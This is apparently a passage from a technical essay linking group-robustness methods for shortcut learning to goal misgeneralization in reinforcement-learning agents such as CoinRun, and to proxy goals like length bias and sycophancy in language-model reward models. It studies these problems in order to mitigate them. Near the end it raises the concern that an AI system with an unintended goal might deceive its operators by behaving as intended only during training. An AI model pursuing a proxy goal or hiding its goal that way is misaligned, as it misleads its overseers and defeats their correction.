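The inner maximum moves each feature vector in the direction that worsens the prediction most, within a radius that shrinks as the group grows. On Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times the radius for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the model must handle more variation in the smallest group. At $\epsilon = 0$, the method is ordinary group DRO.

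The repair keeps most of the accuracy on the first two benchmarks but still loses 18 points on CelebA. It also depends on the group sizes $n_g$, which are often wrong when the groups are inferred. If an algorithm grouped the 56 images of waterbirds on land with 200 others, the radius would shrink by more than half, and those 56 images would lose much of the extra protection.

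## Group inference as a model for finding unintended goals in AI systems

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives wrong labels, while a system trained to act can competently pursue something its designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning trains such a system, called an *agent*, to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. A *proxy goal* is an objective that earned about the same reward as the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new environment but earn little reward there because they act as if they had a different goal.

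### The CoinRun agent

In the simple video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

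In a further test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end. It did so all 114 times it got there, so its proxy was "move right" rather than "reach the wall". The agent's critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the one the agent acted on.

An agent that just runs right will often get the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline, and suggests that the difference may reflect only skill at avoiding hazards.

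Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. Placing coins randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

A maze experiment was less encouraging. An agent playing a mouse searched for cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and learned to run to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, but the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until that region was quite large. One possible reason is that running towards the corner still works fairly well when the cheese is nearby.

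### From shortcuts to proxy goals

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to classifiers' use of unreliable features, and suggest that invariant learning might help against it. The correspondences below extend this comparison to group inference, and are based on analysis rather than experiments.

| Classification | Goals |
|---|---|
| Core feature: the bird | Intended goal: get the coin |
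| Shortcut: the background | Proxy goal: move right |
| Majority group: waterbirds on water | Situations where both goals require the same behaviour: coin at the end |
| Minority group: waterbirds on land | Situations where the goals diverge: coin in the middle |
| Missing group annotation | A proxy that nobody foresaw |
| Error set of a first-stage model | Episodes in which a partly trained agent earns little reward |

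Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the diverging situations precisely. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$. The policy's *regret* is its shortfall from the best achievable reward:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

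A level distinguishes the goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret above a constant $C$. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1 and 2% of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.02 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may produce this policy. Similarly, a classifier can ignore the waterbirds on land with little increase in its average loss. This shows only that the failure is possible, and the CoinRun agents mostly avoided it when 2% of levels distinguished the goals.

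Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an objective much like group DRO's:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta\; G^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on them. If the policy can observe which level it is in, an ideal policy has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum therefore has regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every level, including those it encounters after training. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted proxy goals better than ordinary training, but they did not always find a policy with minimal regret.

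Using regret also avoids singling out examples that are impossible to get right. A blurred picture can end up in an error set because its loss is high, but a level that nobody could solve has zero regret. However, computing regret requires an estimate of the best achievable reward, which a training set of labelled pictures does not provide.

Inferring the diverging situations from an agent's failures requires four conditions:

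- Such situations occur in training.
- The reward in them follows the intended goal.
- The agent learns the proxy before the intended goal.
- Pursuing the proxy in them leads to a visible failure.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable in these situations. They note that work on spurious correlations makes a similar assumption, and that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

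The visibility condition holds only partly even in CoinRun. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 training levels have a randomly placed coin and a partly trained agent runs right. At the 59% success rate above, it would fail in about 820 of the 2,000. If it also died or got stuck in 5% of the other levels, that would add 4,900 failures. The error set would have a recall of 41% and a precision of 14%. Diverging levels would still be seven times as common in the error set as in the training data, so giving that set extra weight might help.

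### Language models trained on human preferences

Developers often train language models on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they choose. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual model of a rater's choice between $y^+$ and $y^-$ is

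$$\Pr(y^+ \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Answer length is a well-known proxy. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that raters chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in five recent reward models.

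The condition that diverging situations occur in training is easy to meet for length, since raters chose the shorter answer in roughly four pairs out of ten. The condition that the reward is correct is much more doubtful, because raters may prefer an answer *because* it is longer. Suppose they judged 1,000 pairs as follows:

| | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
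| Longer answer is better | 450 | 50 |
| Shorter answer is better | 150 | 350 |

Whether an error set helps depends on what the first-stage reward model learned. In the next table, the error set has just enough weight that the feature the first-stage model used becomes uninformative.

| First-stage reward model | Error set | Weight | Longer answer chosen | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
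| None (original data) | – | – | 60% | 80% |
| Uses only length | 400 pairs | 1.5 | 50% | 81% |
| Uses only quality | 200 pairs | 4 | 66% | 50% |

If the first-stage model uses only length, reweighting removes the link between length and the raters' preferences and keeps the link with quality. If the first-stage model recognises quality, the examples it gets wrong are the ones the raters mislabelled, and reweighting teaches the final model to prefer long answers. EIIL fails in the same way on Colored MNIST when there is little label noise.

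A real reward model probably falls between these cases. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs correct and incorrect answers in several styles. In its Easy split the correct answer is longer or more richly formatted, and in its Hard split the incorrect one is. A model that used only style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. Wang and colleagues' ordinary reward model, based on the language model Gemma 2 9B, scored 87.6% and 42.4%. Its errors on preference data would therefore include both pairs it got wrong because of style and pairs the raters got wrong. Reward models also start from pretrained language models, and evidence from pretrained image networks doesn't support a general rule that models learn shortcuts first.

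*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) targets the raters' mistakes, using simulated biased raters. It multiplies the score difference in the formula above by a factor $\beta_i$ for each pair, and lowers this factor when the chosen answer looks biased, so that the choice counts as weaker evidence. In the example, a score for length would reduce the influence of the 150 mistaken choices, but also that of the 450 correct choices of a longer answer. The method also requires someone to specify which bias to measure.

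The visibility condition fails more seriously once the language model trains on the reward model's scores. A reward model that favours long answers gives them high reward, so low-reward episodes would not reveal the problem. Langosco and colleagues distinguish such reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent scores poorly by the training reward. They also raise the concern that a capable system with an unintended goal might deceive its operators. If it behaved as intended during training whenever the two goals called for different behaviour, there would be no errors to collect.

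### Reweighting preference pairs

A direct test of JTT or EIIL on preference data seems to be missing so far. The closest work is Wang and colleagues' *patterning*, which also reweights training examples but doesn't infer groups from errors. It estimates how extra weight on each preference pair would change the reward model's loss on a benchmark. For pair $j$ with loss $\ell_j$, average training loss $L$ and benchmark loss $\phi$, the estimate is

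$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

The covariance is computed across many slightly altered versions of the trained model. If the versions that fit pair $j$ unusually well also do well on the Hard split, $\chi_j$ is negative and extra weight on that pair should lower the Hard loss. Wang and colleagues solve for weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, then retrain the model. A second version of the method sets separate targets for different kinds of task, such as chat and code.

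| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, three splits | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, splits by kind of task | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

The first version narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 to 17 points, but half of that came from lower accuracy on Easy. Accuracy fell slightly on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent test because RM-Bench also defined the target. The same weights also reduced bias in smaller and larger Gemma models and partly reduced it in a Llama model, which suggests that they capture something about the data itself.

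Patterning works without group labels on the training pairs, but it depends on a benchmark that already separates style from correctness. This benchmark serves a similar purpose to a group-labelled validation set, so patterning can't discover a proxy that no benchmark measures.

Other work on reward models relies on invariance or extra information. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye et al., 2025) learns "group-invariant" features, where "group" apparently means a mathematical group of transformations, and reports better accuracy on new kinds of data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum et al., 2025) proves that the non-spurious factors behind preferences are identifiable even without a proxy for the spurious ones. By Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem, this result must depend on assumptions about how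 the data arose. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that adding more preferences of the same kind mainly reinforces the baselines' reliance on spurious features. Its method instead collects reasons for some of the choices to help the reward model learn what the rater was judging.

### Shortcuts written as small programs

An error set can't tell anyone what the proxy is. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, look for shortcuts in text that a person can read and a computer can check:

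1. Show a language model batches of training texts without labels, and ask it for surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Keep the patterns whose link with a label holds in two separate parts of the data.
3. Have a language model edit texts to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label. Count the pattern as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than three points on average.
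4. Run the programs on the training data to form groups, and use these groups for deep feature reweighting or another correction method.

On MultiNLI, the method selected ten patterns, including negation and word overlap between the two sentences. BERT used nine of them, while RoBERTa, a related network, used only six. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't show which shortcut a given model has learned. Testing didn't show that either network used the pattern most strongly linked to its label, but that test had only 27 edited examples.

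On CivilComments, deep feature reweighting with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Ravuru and Srivastava compare this with the 70.1% that earlier work reported for hand-labelled groups. The patterns covered six of the eight annotated identities, missing "male" and "female". As a control, they tested 13 sentiment-word patterns on film reviews and found that BERT relied on none of them.

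Showing that a model uses a pattern doesn't show that the pattern is spurious. One CivilComments pattern detects words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing it had the largest effect of all ten patterns. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so discouraging the model from using them could remove a core feature.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on the preference pairs of RewardBench 2. In safety questions, apologetic answers were chosen more often (odds ratio 25.5), though an apology may be part of a correct refusal. In mathematics, answers with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were chosen more often (22.7). In the Focus subset, answers of more than 300 words were *rejected* more often (6.4), the opposite of the usual length bias. The researchers did not test any reward model on these patterns, so the results show correlations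 in a benchmark, not proxies that a model has learned.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) tests the reward model directly. Its search repeatedly proposes candidate biases, tests them and refines the promising ones. It found both known and new biases in a leading reward model. This method comes closer to finding a proxy that nobody foresaw. UNMASK can only find patterns that a short program can detect in the text, so it cannot find a goal such as sounding convincing to the rater.

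### When the goals never diverge in training

If the coin lies at the end of every training level, an agent that runs right makes no mistakes that reveal its proxy. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which its training reward did not rule out. They also trained an agent to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests.

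DivDis, the method of Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, keeps several explanations of the training data instead of one. It trains a network with several output heads $f_i$ that must all fit the labelled data but give unrelated predictions on unlabelled data from the conditions of use:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

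The mutual information $I$ measures how much one head's predictions reveal about another's, and the last term prevents a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label. Suppose all four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the unlabelled pictures. A head that recognises birds and one that recognises backgrounds have a mutual information of zero. Two identical heads have 0.69 nats, and so do two heads that always disagree, which is why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement. A person then labels a few pictures on which the heads disagree, and the most accurate head becomes the final classifier.

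Lee and colleagues removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set. Their method, DivDis, reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks. With four labels from the new conditions, it did better than deep feature reweighting did with 128 labels. But on the ordinary CelebA benchmark, DivDis reached 55.0%, far below the 81.1% that JTT reached with group labels for tuning.

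DivDis needs unlabelled pictures in which some birds appear against backgrounds that don't match their type, and Lee and colleagues used the balanced Waterbirds validation set for this. If every unlabelled picture had a matching background, a model head that classified by bird and one that classified by background would agree on all of them, and the method couldn't separate the two.

Similar ideas apply to agents and reward models. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* continued to learn on levels with moved coins, without reward information from those levels, and went back for coins where the standard agent stayed stuck. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adds unlabelled examples from the new conditions to the labelled preferences. In a test of picking the odd food out of a list, a reward model trained only on lists of fruit, for example, could learn to reward "not a fruit".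 It often did no better than chance on other foods, while the model that also trained on unlabelled examples learned the intended rule.

Researchers can also create the missing situations. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model add a bias it has already discovered to rejected answers while changing their quality as little as possible. The new pairs form a minority group in which the biased answer loses. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) does something similar for robots. When a laptop and a cup stood close together, no model could learn from corrections of the robot's movements that only the laptop mattered. After people moved the laptop away, one of the models learned this.

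One could in principle apply DivDis to preferences by training two reward models that agree on the existing pairs, then asking raters to judge new pairs on which the models disagree. This would require far fewer judgements than labelling a whole dataset. But if one model rewards length and the other rewards quality, raters who prefer long answers would select the wrong one.
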